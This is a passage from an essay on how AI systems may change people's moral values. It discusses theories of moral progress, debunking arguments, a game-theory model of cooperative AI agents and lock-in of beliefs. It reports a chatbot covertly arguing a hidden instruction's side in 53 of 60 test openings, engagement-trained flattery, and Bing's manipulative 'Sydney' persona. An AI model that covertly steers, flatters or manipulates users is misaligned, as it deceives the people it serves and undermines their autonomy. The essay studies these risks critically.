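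| OpenAI's Model Spec | Steering users towards the assistant's own agenda | Yes, there must be an agenda | Allowed, but the assistant should by default present contested questions from several sides |

The company rules restrict open persuasion more than the law does. Anthropic's reason for caution is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Both companies still let users ask for a one-sided essay, which seems sensible, since the user knows it will be one-sided.

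Written rules don't guarantee how a model will behave. The platform that Velez and colleagues built ran partly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. In a test of the hidden instruction on basic income, the model argued the side it was given in 53 of 60 simulated openings. A sentence or two about a policy may not count as manipulation under Anthropic's rules, but it was influence the user was not supposed to notice. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could send it the same questions every month and look for a new slant. Such an audit would detect the hints about basic income more easily than a year of sympathetic replies to one tired volunteer, which only Ruth and the company can read.

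## What would make a change in values moral progress

Suppose an auditor reads every conversation between Ruth and her chatbot and finds no flattery, hidden agenda or pressure. Her friends could still believe that she now cares about something less important than she used to. They would be using a substantive standard, which judges the new values themselves. Anyone who calls a change progress needs such a standard too, because a fair process can lead to bad values, as it did for the man who reasoned his way to believing he owed the poor nothing.

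### Four accounts of progress

For moral realists, progress means getting closer to a truth that doesn't depend on anyone's approval, as astronomers did when they stopped believing that the sun goes round the earth. On this view, Martin improved because immigrants never deserved his contempt, and his regret doesn't alter that. Nor does it matter to the result whether a teacher or a machine changed his mind, so a realist could welcome the change a manipulative chatbot produced and still condemn its methods. But nobody can look up the moral truth. If Ruth's friends tell her that strangers' needs really do outweigh her rest, she can reply that they are only stating their own values more confidently.

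The philosopher Philip Kitcher tries to do without such a truth. In *Moral Progress* (2021), he measures progress from where people start, by whether they solve problems in living together. His main examples are the abolition of slavery, wider opportunities for women and the acceptance of same-sex love. In each case, a society had ignored the complaints of people it excluded. Nickel (2025), in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, explains that for Kitcher a set of values improves as it becomes more acceptable to dissenters in an ideal conversation. So when AI changes people's values, we should ask whether the new values answer anybody's complaint better than the old ones did. Ruth's new values solve a problem for her, but the people the campaign now turns away would object to them.

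An AI system could also end a conflict by making the people with the grievance stop minding. Kitcher recognises this danger and calls it false consciousness, but applying that label requires someone to judge that contented people are wrong about their own situation. A reviewer of Kitcher's earlier book *The Ethical Project* adds that readers will still want to know whether it is good for ethics to do the job he gives it.

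In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell doubt that moral progress is any one thing. They list several kinds, such as reasoning better about moral questions and no longer condemning harmless behaviour. They focus most on inclusion, which means extending moral concern to people or animals that a society had left out. They think inclusion is fragile because people tend to narrow their concern when outsiders seem threatening. A recommender system that showed Martin one frightening story after another could undo his teacher's work without offering any argument. Judged by inclusion alone, Ruth has gone backwards, since she cares less about strangers than she did. But wider concern isn't always better, as with Armstrong's altruist, who ended up objecting to the destruction of any object.

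Anti-realists deny that any values are correct independently of people's attitudes, so for them a change can only be progress from some standpoint. They can still criticise a change in values. Ruth's friends, for example, can sincerely call her change a loss and try to win her back, though they can't claim that she has overlooked a moral fact. If an AI system has changed people's standpoint along with their values, an anti-realist who criticises the change has to do so from a different standpoint and explain why they chose it.

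### Values that would have appeared anyway

Even without agreeing on what progress is, we can ask whether a particular process tends to produce it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, describe someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief may still be true, and one species of baobab does come from Australia. But the person has lost their reason for believing it, because the pill would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.

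A debunking argument applies this reasoning to values. If a process would have produced a value whether or not it was right, the fact that it did produce it is no evidence in its favour. In terms of probabilities:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{produced})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{produced})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{produced}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{produced}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

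The left side is the odds that the value is right, given that the process produced it. Suppose Ruth starts with odds of 1 to 1 that her rest should come before the campaign. A wise friend would persuade her of this view 60% of the time if it is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. The last fraction is then 3, so if the friend persuades her, the odds rise to 3 to 1. If a chatbot would persuade her 60% of the time in either case, the fraction is 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 1 even after it persuades her.

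If the developer had trained the chatbot for engagement, it would have rewarded whatever brought users back the next evening. Praise of rest would have brought Ruth back because it soothed her, and it would have soothed her just as much if she ought to have stayed with the campaign. The same training would have taught the system to encourage the grievances of a user who enjoyed hearing that others had wronged him. Engagement might be positively correlated with good advice, since people return to advisers who help them. But if good advice is often unwelcome, the correlation could be negative. The fraction would then be below 1, and Ruth's conviction would be slight evidence against its own truth.

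Ruth may still be right to rest, since she may have other reasons that don't depend on the chatbot, such as her blood pressure. The argument only means that she can't count having been persuaded as support for resting.

Ruth can fairly reply that her friends' values came from processes no better than hers. Evolution shaped everyone's concern for family and friends, and parents passed on the morality of their time and place. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) uses this point against realism. If natural selection had nothing to do with moral truth, our values could be right only by coincidence, as if we had set out for Bermuda, let the wind and tides steer, and happened to arrive. Realists could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths, but biologists can explain our values more simply by noting that people who cared about their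 children left more descendants.

Street points out that anti-realists can escape this dilemma because they don't think there is an independent truth for evolution to have missed. She favours constructivism, the view that moral facts depend on what follows from people's own moral attitudes by a certain procedure. Dale and Saad compare this to etiquette. Nobody worries that our table manners fail to match the true ones, because different attitudes would have made different manners correct. But on this view, if being brought up by chatbots trained for engagement gave a generation different attitudes, different moral facts would hold for that generation. An anti-realist who dislikes that generation's values would have to find a conflict between those values and other things the same people care about.

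Realists have a different answer. Vavova argues in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* that we can't discover that our moral beliefs are probably mistaken without assuming something about morality. If we can assume, for example, that pain is bad and that children matter, we can use those assumptions to check the moral beliefs evolution gave us and correct the errors. Without any such assumptions, we can't tell that evolution led us astray, since caring about one's children might be exactly right. Either way, evolution's influence doesn't justify general scepticism about morality.

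Ruth can't dismiss the complaint against her chatbot by pointing out that everyone's values have a history. Dale and Saad distinguish global debunking arguments, which target all moral values, from local ones, which target particular values. Philosophers have aimed local arguments at selfishness, the desire for retribution, and the habit of putting humans above other animals. Global arguments are less plausible, because we may have more reason to reject an argument that would overturn most of what we believe than to accept it. The argument about Ruth's love of rest is local. She still has her fondness for her friends, her dislike of being flattered and her pity for people sleeping outside, and she can use them to examine the new value. But debunking is less help to people whose values an AI system has changed more, because they have fewer other values left to check the new ones with.

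### How technology has changed morals before

Many technologies before AI have changed what people think is right. In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) study changes in what they call social morality, which is people's beliefs about right and wrong and how they act on them. They leave open whether moral truth ever changes, so they can explain a change in social morality without calling it progress.

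One example is the mechanical ventilator. It let doctors keep a body going after the brain had stopped working, so they could preserve organs that would previously have been lost. This raised the new question of whether it was acceptable to keep bodies alive for that purpose. Most ethicists decided it was, preferably with consent given beforehand, and brain death entered medicine as a new understanding of death.

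New options can also take away excuses. Before people carried phones, nobody had to explain being unreachable outside the house. Now anyone who chooses to be unreachable may have to justify it.

Danaher and Sætra identify six mechanisms. AI could plausibly work through all of them.

| Mechanism | How an AI system could change morals this way |
|---|---|
| Adding options | A widow can talk to a simulation of her husband, so the family must decide whether doing so honours him |
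| Changing the cost of decisions | A landlord can screen a thousand applicants in a minute and stops thinking that each deserves a hearing |
| Enabling new relationships | People become attached to a chatbot and wonder whether they owe it anything |
| Changing burdens and expectations within relationships | A friend who replies the next day begins to seem neglectful |
| Changing the balance of power | A patient who understands her illness expects her doctor to consult her |
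| Changing perception | A man who learns to think of tiredness as a low battery no longer sees rest as laziness |

Several of these could have affected Ruth at once. The chatbot gave her something to talk to at eleven at night, made her friends seem slow and distracted, and taught her the vocabulary of burnout. Only the vocabulary depends on what the chatbot told her. An auditor who looked for persuasion in the conversations would miss the effect of having the chatbot available.

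*Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (Van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) offers an account of why people revise their values at such times. Following the American philosopher John Dewey, it treats values as tools for judging situations. People carry values over from earlier experience, share them to some extent, and use them as hypotheses that may fail in new circumstances. A technology changes values by creating what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, in which people feel unsettled before they can say what the problem is. They investigate, try out a response, and may end up with a revised or new value.

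On this pragmatist account, some changes in values look like sensible repairs. But this kind of inquiry starts with unease, so a chatbot that soothes people risks weakening their reason to inquire. Ruth felt uneasy about leaving the shelter short of volunteers, and if that feeling had lasted, she might have worked out a better arrangement with the campaign. The chatbot relieved it every evening, which gave her less reason to look for one.

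A technology can change different people's values in different ways, so asking whether "the" change in values was progress assumes that there was only one. Nickel describes Jones, a teenager in Sacramento in the 1990s who discovers the internet and comes to value open access and playful anonymous friendship. Jones gives up no old values, since he had none about life online. The contraceptive pill is a more troubling case. It is usually said to have helped replace chastity and fidelity with sexual freedom, but many Black Americans also knew birth-limiting technology through forced sterilisation and the stigma attached to their having children.

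### Privacy from both sides

People have argued about privacy for as long as they have worried about surveillance technology. Van de Poel and Kudina observe that even glass office doors lower the value of privacy, lead people to expect openness at work, and encourage employees to behave as if someone were watching.

Suppose the people of a small town let AI assistants read their messages and medical records and listen to their conversations at dinner. The assistants are extremely useful. Ten years later, few people care much about privacy, and a guest who asks her hosts to switch their assistant off seems to have something to hide.

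One can easily describe this as a loss. People got used to the assistants because refusing them was tiresome. That would have happened whether or not privacy mattered, so their indifference isn't evidence that privacy doesn't matter. A woman hiding from a violent husband is now easier to find. Employees who want to start a union can no longer discuss it over dinner without wondering who may see the record.

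But the old privacy also did some harm. Neighbours who saw bruises said nothing because they thought a marriage was nobody else's business. People with depression hid it and assumed they were unusual. Secrecy about pay made it easier to pay women less. If the townspeople now know how common these troubles are, they may feel less shame and get help sooner. Buchanan and Powell could count this as progress, because people have stopped condemning something harmless.

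On Kitcher's view, we should listen to both the wife whom the old silence trapped and the woman whom the new openness exposes. Both have a fair complaint, and neither the old value placed on privacy nor the new indifference to it resolves both. The pragmatist account helps to explain why, since privacy served two purposes. It spared people embarrassment, a protection they may need less as shame fades, and it protected them from others with power over them, which they need more now that a company can hear their dinner conversations. The town has improved in the first respect and lost something in the second. A realist could agree, and would add that people have a real interest in being safe from the powerful even if they have stopped noticing it. For an anti-realist, the verdict depends on how much weight candour and safety from the powerful have from a given standpoint.

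### An artificial moral advisor

Some philosophers hope that AI designed for the purpose will improve people's values. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu propose software that would learn a person's moral principles, gather the relevant facts, and advise which option fits those principles best. The idea comes from Firth's ideal observer, but the advisor would work from each user's values instead of one set for everybody. Someone who cares about farm animals and the climate could ask it which dinner to buy. Its advice, unlike the user's own judgment, would not be affected by hunger or haste, and it could point out when a past choice conflicted with a principle the user now holds.

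In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers object that such an advisor leaves its user passive. A person who follows its advice may behave better without understanding any more than before. They prefer an assistant that asks questions and helps people reason for themselves, similar to the Socratic assistants Koralus proposes.

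Advice that starts from users' own values can also help them live by bad ones. Before Martin met his teacher, such advice could have helped him live consistently with his contempt for immigrants. Pointing out inconsistency doesn't necessarily help either, since Giovanni could become consistent by caring less about drowning children.

Supplying facts is more promising, because some bad values rest on false beliefs. If Martin despised immigrants partly because he thought most of them were criminals, accurate figures would remove one reason for his contempt. The advisor would still have to choose which facts to mention. Also, in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, listeners could hardly tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones.

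AI may also be able to widen people's sympathy, since the AI in those experiments raised more for charity than professional fundraisers did. Most substantive standards would count the extra money as a good result. But the same skill can push people in other directions, and Teng and colleagues' chatbot shifted moral judgements both ways. These findings show that AI can influence people, and that whoever writes its instructions chooses the direction.

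In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated ethical advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Yet Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found in the same year that language models had a stronger bias towards inaction than people did in moral dilemmas. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Newer models may do better, but users who ask a question only once would not discover the problem. High ratings are therefore weak evidence that an AI advisor is improving anyone. A more informative study would test whether people who had used one for a year reasoned better about cases they had never discussed with it.

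Lu (2026) argues in *Meta-ethics and AI* that the ethics of present AI systems is an extension of their designers' ethics, because engineers decide which values to train into them. Lu also claims that language models cannot reason about morality because they predict the next word. This is less convincing, since a system might need to reason to predict well. But the influence of designers could limit moral progress through AI. If a model widens its users' sympathies, it will probably do so in the directions its developer thought of, and the developer may share the blind spots of its time.

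### Observers have values too

Experiments on the "true self", the deepest and most authentic part of a person, suggest that someone who has not changed is no better placed than Ruth to judge whether she has improved. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people are more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they consider good, and that observers' own values affect what they take another person's true self to be.

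Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the experiments, which had originally involved 130 and 201 people, with 803 Americans. Participants imagined someone "different from you in almost every way" who had changed for the better, for the worse, or in a neutral way, such as coming to prefer cats to dogs. They rated from 1 to 9 how far the person's final state reflected the true self. Changes for the better averaged 6.81, neutral changes 5.74 and changes for the worse 5.23. When participants had to choose between the true self, a "surface self" learned from society, and neither, the contrast was often sharp, though the pattern did not hold for every story. In a story about alcoholism, 65% saw the true self in the change for the better and 35% saw it in the change for the worse.

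In the other experiment, the person's values became more liberal or more conservative. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the change came from the person's true self emerging.

| Participants | Change towards liberal values | Change towards conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Liberals and conservatives each thought a change revealed the person's real self when they agreed with it, and this political effect was much larger than in the original study. The participants judged brief descriptions of strangers, so people might be fairer to a friend they know well. Some philosophers would defend the first result because they think everyone's deepest self aims at the good. But they can't defend both rows of the table, since the liberals and conservatives read about the same changes.

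Ruth's friends probably think that the campaigner was the real Ruth and that the chatbot suppressed her. A yoga teacher who met her last month might think that the real Ruth has now emerged. Each may be calling the Ruth they admire the real one. This makes claims about someone's real self risky as evidence of corruption, and a company could also misuse them by claiming that its product helps people become who they truly are.

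Observers also misjudge whole societies. For *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 survey questions that asked a total of 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019 whether morality had changed. On 84% of the questions, most people reported a decline, and they were no more likely to do so in later years than in earlier ones. Surveys in 59 other countries gave similar results. In one of the researchers' own studies, 347 Americans rated on a seven-point scale how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in different years. Their average ratings were 5.20 for the year they were born, 4.89 for the year they turned 20, and 4.28 for 2020.

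Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked at 107 questions about people's current behaviour, such as whether someone had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. More than 4 million Americans had answered these between 1965 and 2020. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in the answers. PsyPost's *Psychologists have identified a pervasive illusion* (2023) reports that cooperation in experimental games rose by about 10 percentage points between 1956 and 2017, but that people paid for accurate estimates thought it had fallen by about 10 points.

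Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people perceive moral decline because they hear mostly bad news about strangers today and because bad memories fade faster than good ones. This explanation fits their findings that participants thought the people they knew personally had improved and saw no decline before their own birth. But the researchers accept that these findings don't prove it.

*Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* criticises the evidence because most of the questions about current behaviour cover only 2000 to 2015, and because a change can be large even when the year explains little of the variation in answers. In one series, the share of Americans who considered other people trustworthy fell from about 45% to 30% over some 50 years, yet the year explained only 0.8% of the variation. The arithmetic supports the essay's second point. With a steady fall of that size, the year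 accounts for a variance of about $0.15^2/12 \approx 0.0019$, while individual yes-or-no answers have a total variance of about $0.375 \times 0.625 \approx 0.234$. The first is 0.8% of the second, although most people would call a 15-point fall in trust large.

The essay's other objection is that none of the questions about current behaviour concerned sex, religion, patriotism or hard work. Someone born in 1940 may have learned that morality meant going to church, staying chaste until marriage and avoiding drugs. By 2020, church membership had fallen from 75% to 50%, and marijuana use had risen from 4% to 49%. That person sees a real decline by the standards of 1940, because values had changed and later generations were no longer trying to meet those standards.

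The two explanations can both be true, since bad memories of strangers' behaviour may fade while people keep the standards they grew up with. Either would lead people to report moral decline whatever AI was doing, so a survey in which most people said chatbots were ruining the nation's morals would be weak evidence that they were. It would still be wrong to dismiss every such complaint as nostalgia, because people who always expect a decline will sometimes be right.

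### When keeping old values is the mistake

*The Reversal Test* (Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, 2006) proposes a test that can be applied to the view that every change in values is a loss. Under this test, people who think it would be bad to move some quantity in either direction should explain why the present amount is the best. If they can't, they may simply be attached to the way things are.

Suppose we could score Ruth's concern for strangers, and it fell from 70 to 60 during her year with the chatbot. Her friends call this a loss. If they think a rise to 80 would also have been a loss, they need to explain why 70 was right, since she reached it through her upbringing and a leaflet someone happened to hand her. If they think 80 would have been better still, they are defending the view that more concern for strangers is better, not Ruth's old values, and they should argue for that view directly.

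Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be good reasons to keep things as they are, such as the cost or risk of a transition. Values are a harder case because people use them to decide what counts as an improvement. A mother may not want to love her children more or less than she does, and she needn't be biased, since her love determines what she considers best. Their test therefore works better against outsiders who claim an independent standard than against people who speak from their own values. It also doesn't settle who may change somebody's values, or how.

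Ammann argues that a society that kept people like Daniel from pursuits that might change them would be authoritarian, even if it never interfered with the values they already had. Ammann appeals to people's freedom to shape their own lives and to Rawls's test of choosing rules for a society without knowing one's place in it. Someone who didn't know whether they would grow up as Martin or as the man at the corner shop would want Martin to be able to change. Mill's argument for liberty supports the same conclusion. People have often been wrong about what is right, so they should protect their ability to change their minds.

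A change in values can be blocked even if nobody forbids it. Ammann builds on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of "value collapse", in which people express a value as a simple measure and gradually stop noticing whatever the measure leaves out. A school that tracks grade averages, for example, may pay less and less attention to curiosity. AI could strengthen this effect because it pursues a stated measure so efficiently. A human recruiter sometimes comes across an odd candidate and realises that the firm has been looking for the wrong qualities. A system that ranks applicants by the firm's existing criteria will put that candidate at the bottom, so the firm won't learn that its criteria were wrong.

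Ammann's example of the same thing in private life is George, who asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If the assistant chooses whatever best fits the values he already has, he will probably enjoy it, but he will be less likely to find a hobby he would have had to learn to love. This is a milder obstacle than reward lock-in, since the assistant makes George less likely to change but doesn't pull him back when he does.

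People who already knew what their deepest values were, and that those values were right, could sensibly want only better ways of serving them and have no reason to want them to change. But people can be sure of their values without knowing that they are right, as Martin was before he met his teacher. Ammann's argument supports protecting only legitimate changes, so it gives a developer no reason to let a chatbot wear down Ruth's commitment by flattering her.

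The remedy for George could be quite small. His assistant could occasionally suggest something his history gives it no reason to think he would like, and tell him so. He might sleep through his first concert, as Daniel did, and then decide for himself whether to go to another.

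## When a whole society's values change

A test built for George or Ruth may not work for a whole country. George can go to a concert and decide for himself whether he likes jazz, but a country has no single mind that can decide. Suppose 60% of adults in Ruth's country think they owe some of their free time to strangers. Fifteen years later, when nearly everyone talks to chatbots, only 45% think so.

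### From 60% to 45%

The adults may have changed their minds. If 15 percent of them went through a year like Ruth's, each has an old self and a new self, so the tests for individuals apply to each of them.

The share of adults holding the old value may also have fallen without any adult changing their mind. Suppose a quarter of the adults died in those years, and 80% of them held the old value, while only 20% of the young adults who replaced them hold it. The overall share then falls by 15 points, a quarter of the 60-point difference.

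Or children may have kept taking their values from their parents, while people who care little about strangers had more children or immigrated in greater numbers. Such people can also gain influence without becoming more numerous, for example by coming to run the schools and the companies that train the chatbots.

Only people who have changed their minds can approve of the change, or object to it, as something that happened to them. Sociologists have tried to find out how common such people are by interviewing the same Americans repeatedly. Kiley and Vaisey (2020, *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*) found that most changes were short-lived or due to measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more likely among young people and on high-profile issues. Vaisey and Kiley (2021, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*)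 applied another method to more than 500 survey questions and found even stronger evidence that most answers reflect dispositions people settled into before adulthood. In slides on a survey with up to 17 rounds, Vaisey (2023, *How common is opinion change*) concluded that most cultural change today comes from new generations replacing old ones, though very prominent issues such as gay rights may be exceptions.

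These surveys predate chatbots, which may be better than neighbours and newspapers at changing adults' minds. But if the pattern holds, experiments that test adults before and after a conversation with an AI cover the smaller part of the problem.

Suppose Lena has had an AI tutor since she was five and has never thought she owed strangers any of her weekends. She didn't give up an earlier value, so she has no earlier view to compare with her present one. As an adult, she can still apply Christman's test by learning how the tutor worked and asking whether she accepts that as part of her life story. Others can check whether her upbringing left her able to question what it taught her. But Lena and all her classmates might pass both tests, yet far fewer people would be willing to help at the shelter.

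Adding up individual verdicts can mislead even when adults do change their minds. Suppose forty volunteers leave the shelter over five years, each for reasons she would still endorse after any amount of reflection, and the shelter closes as a result. Each volunteer can approve of her own decision and still be sorry that the shelter closed. A survey that covered only their own lives would show that they were content but miss their regret about the closure.

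### An AI that can only cooperate

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) describes mathematically how cooperative values could decline without anyone persuading anyone else. The model starts with a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two strangers make a deal and each can cooperate or cheat. In the paper's example, both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0.

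Selfish people care only about their own points, so they always cheat. The others are "conditional cooperators", who get satisfaction worth an extra 3 points when both sides cooperate. This makes mutual cooperation worth 6 to them, more than the 5 they could get by cheating. But they can't see who is selfish. If the other person cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating is worth $6p$ and cheating is worth $5p + (1-p)$, so cooperating is at least as good as cheating only if $p$ is at least one half.

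Suppose 40% of the population are conditional cooperators. That is too few for any of them to risk cooperating, so everyone cheats and gets 1 point.

Now everyone starts using AI agents to make deals. An ordinary agent leaves its user free to cheat, while a "moral" agent can only cooperate. Each side can see which kind the other is using. A conditional cooperator who picks the moral agent proves that she will cooperate, so other conditional cooperators will cooperate with her, but selfish people will see the same proof and cheat her.

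Let $x$ be the share of conditional cooperators in the population and $m$ the share of them who use the moral agent. A conditional cooperator who switches to the moral agent gains 5 when she meets a fellow cooperator with an ordinary agent, because they now cooperate instead of cheating each other. She loses 1 whenever she meets a selfish person. Against someone with a moral agent it makes no difference, because she would have cooperated anyway. When both kinds of agent are in use, the gains and losses balance:

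$$5x(1-m) = 1-x$$

At $x = 0.4$ this gives $m = 0.7$, so seven in ten conditional cooperators use the moral agent. The same calculation gives the points people earn as the cooperators become rarer.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using the moral agent | Their average points | Selfish people's average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
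| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the moral agent is introduced, people who had never dared to cooperate begin to do so, and both groups earn more than 1 point on average. But selfish people gain most, and Ao and Wu assume, as evolutionary models usually do, that the type of person who earns more becomes more common. As conditional cooperators become rarer, fewer of them find the moral agent worth using. Their decline stops at one-sixth of the population, when nobody uses it any more. Without the moral agent, everyone would have gone on earning 1 point, and conditional cooperators would have remained 40% of the population.

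The decline goes further when the agent's morality is easier to see. By Ao and Wu's formulas, if people can tell which agent they face only 80% of the time, the decline stops earlier, at about 21%. The decline also goes further if the moral agent sometimes lets its user cheat. With a failure rate of 10%, it ends at about 15.5%, because the agent still wins other people's trust, which its user can exploit when it fails.

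The result can change if people are allowed to refuse to deal with each other. Everyone, including the selfish, might then use the moral agent and turn away anyone who doesn't. Selfish people go along with this because otherwise nobody would deal with them. Everyone earns 3 points, and the cooperators stop declining. However, Ao and Wu prove that other stable patterns of behaviour are also possible, and that selfish people still come out ahead in some of them. Cooperators don't come out ahead in any stable pattern. So a right to refuse can protect cooperative values, but it isn't guaranteed to.

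This is pure theory, and nobody has observed such a decline. It also doesn't specify how earning more makes a type more common. If better-off people have more children who turn out like them, the process would take generations. If people copy whoever is doing well, it could be quick, but then some people would be changing their values, and the tests for individuals would apply to them.

### Who has lost anything?

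If cooperation declines only through births, no cooperator becomes less cooperative, so nobody has grounds to complain that an AI changed them. The selfish people born later aren't damaged cooperators either, because they were always selfish.

The remaining cooperators can complain that fewer and fewer people will deal honestly with them. By the time cooperators make up only 20% of the society, they also earn slightly less than they did before the moral agent existed. Today's cooperators can complain too, if they care how people will treat each other after their own deaths. But a selfish descendant could reply that this is only a preference held by people who are now dead.

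Even the descendant should recognise one loss. In a society of cheats everyone gets 1 point, and in a society of cooperators everyone gets 3. A selfish person would most like to be a cheat among cooperators, but would still rather live in the cooperative society than in their own. They can therefore endorse their own values and regret that so many others share them. Ruth's country is a harder case than this model, because people who care less about strangers may not mind living among others who feel the same.

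It has also become harder for the society to reach cooperation without any AI. When 40% of people were cooperators, an increase of ten percentage points would have been enough to make cooperation possible. Now that only one-sixth are, it would take an increase of more than 33 percentage points. Comparing people's earnings at the beginning and the end would not reveal this loss, because everyone earns 1 point at both times.

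### Descendants have never shared their ancestors' values

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that this problem is specific to AI. *AI fear is mostly fear of future* argues that our descendants were never going to share our values. People are very malleable, and over the last 100,000 years their cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and economic growth. Hanson expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold within about a century. At fifty times today's rate, twenty years would bring as much change as a thousand years do now, and grandparents could find their grandchildren as foreign as people from another era.

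In a later post, *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson says that descendants have also tended to win their conflicts with their ancestors, and that preventing this would take unprecedented power over them. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) responds to people who fear AI because training gives little idea of what goals a system will eventually have. He argues that natural selection and culture also shape people in ways that are hard to predict, so if unpredictability were enough to make AI a catastrophe, any descendants who differed much from us would be one too.

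In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith partly accepts the comparison but draws a different lesson. If future people's values really would look worthless to us, even after full reflection, we have a reason to want more influence over them, and it would be odd to conclude instead that we should worry less about AI.

Carlsmith argues that we can't justify the change in values since ancient Greece just by saying we are glad the Greeks didn't prevent it. Descendants who wanted to fill the world with suffering would be just as glad that nobody had stopped them. A better question is whether the Greeks would have been glad on reflection. Aristotle defended slavery, but perhaps someone could have convinced him that he was wrong. In that case, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't easily use this answer because he has argued that reasoning had little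 to do with how values changed.

The long history of drift in values doesn't make such drift harmless. But anyone who would accept a change in values if television had caused it, yet calls the same change a disaster when AI causes it, needs to explain what is different about AI.

### What might be different about AI

One possible reason for concern is speed. Hanson doesn't see why clock time should matter, as opposed to how many events people live through. That would be a good reply if everything sped up together, but children still take about twenty years to grow up, and courts and schools take years to respond to a new problem. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, Hanson also pointed out that faster change creates more conflict between generations whose lives overlap. Speed is therefore a reason for concern, though it would apply equally to any other technology that changed people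 as fast.

AI may also become a common source of values for very many people. Religions and state broadcasters have done this before, but a medieval peasant heard the Church's teaching from a local priest, with local customs mixed in. If a few companies' models advise a billion people, the same mistake can reach all of them at once. Hanson has reason to take this seriously, since *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a summary of Hanson's work on culture, reports the worry that the world has far less cultural variety than it used to and much weaker selection between good and bad cultures. This seems a stronger reason for concern than speed, because a mistake that everyone shares is also harder to notice. It supports having many different advisers more than having no AI.

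Self-interested influence is much less distinctive of AI. Kings, churches and advertisers all wanted something from the people whose values they shaped, as the companies that sell chatbots do now. But kings needed people as soldiers and taxpayers, and churches needed them as believers.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Ammann helped to write, examines that dependence. It treats beliefs, practices and values as variants that compete to spread. Until now, every variant has needed human hosts, which has kept culture roughly in line with human welfare in two ways. Variants that helped people, such as good recipes or ways of settling quarrels, often spread because their hosts did well. Harmful variants spread too, but those that did severe damage tended to disappear when the communities that held them lost out to others.

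Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI is the first technology that could replace people in every part of this process. Printing presses copied books, but people still wrote, chose and read them. AI systems can already write and recommend songs and essays, and in time much of the audience may be other AI systems. An ideology that was terrible for people could then survive even if few people did. It could also spread before societies developed what Kulveit and colleagues call cultural "antibodies", such as the wariness of spam that people slowly learned.

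They give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 sometimes took on a moody and manipulative personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. Models from other companies then slipped into a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, but the pattern spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

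This can matter even if people are neither poor nor silenced. Kulveit and colleagues compare a possible future to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but whose cultures have little influence on the states they live in. Human culture as a whole might likewise flourish but have little influence on what comes next.

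This is the only one of the four reasons that would make AI different in kind from earlier influences, but it is also the most speculative. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose control of their institutions. The objection is fair, since a society with failing institutions might not be able to keep building better AI. The old safeguard was also weak, as Kulveit and colleagues admit. Slavery lasted for thousands of years in otherwise successful societies because it was kept going by the success of people it did not harm.

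If the values Lena grows up with spread because they suit AI systems, their success is no evidence that they are good for her. That is true even if, as Hanson could add, AI systems will be our descendants too and will inherit a good deal from us.

### When an opinion returns as evidence

Suppose Ruth tells her chatbot that people should look after themselves first. The developer trains the next version on conversations like hers, and that version tells her that many thoughtful people put themselves first. She takes this as independent support and becomes more confident, without noticing that she is counting her own opinion twice. Her next conversations are used to train the following version, which states the view even more strongly.

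Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could fix a whole population's views in place. They use "lock-in" to mean that a belief or value has become dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. Others in the dispute use it to mean that values can no longer be revised, even for good reasons.

In their mathematical model, one AI system and a number of people all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. The people keep receiving fresh but imprecise evidence. They tell the AI what they believe, it combines their beliefs, and it passes the result back to everyone. Let $N$ be the number of people plus the AI, $\lambda_1$ the weight the AI gives to each person's stated belief, and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's stated belief as much as one's own. The group is certain to settle on a wrong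 answer if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

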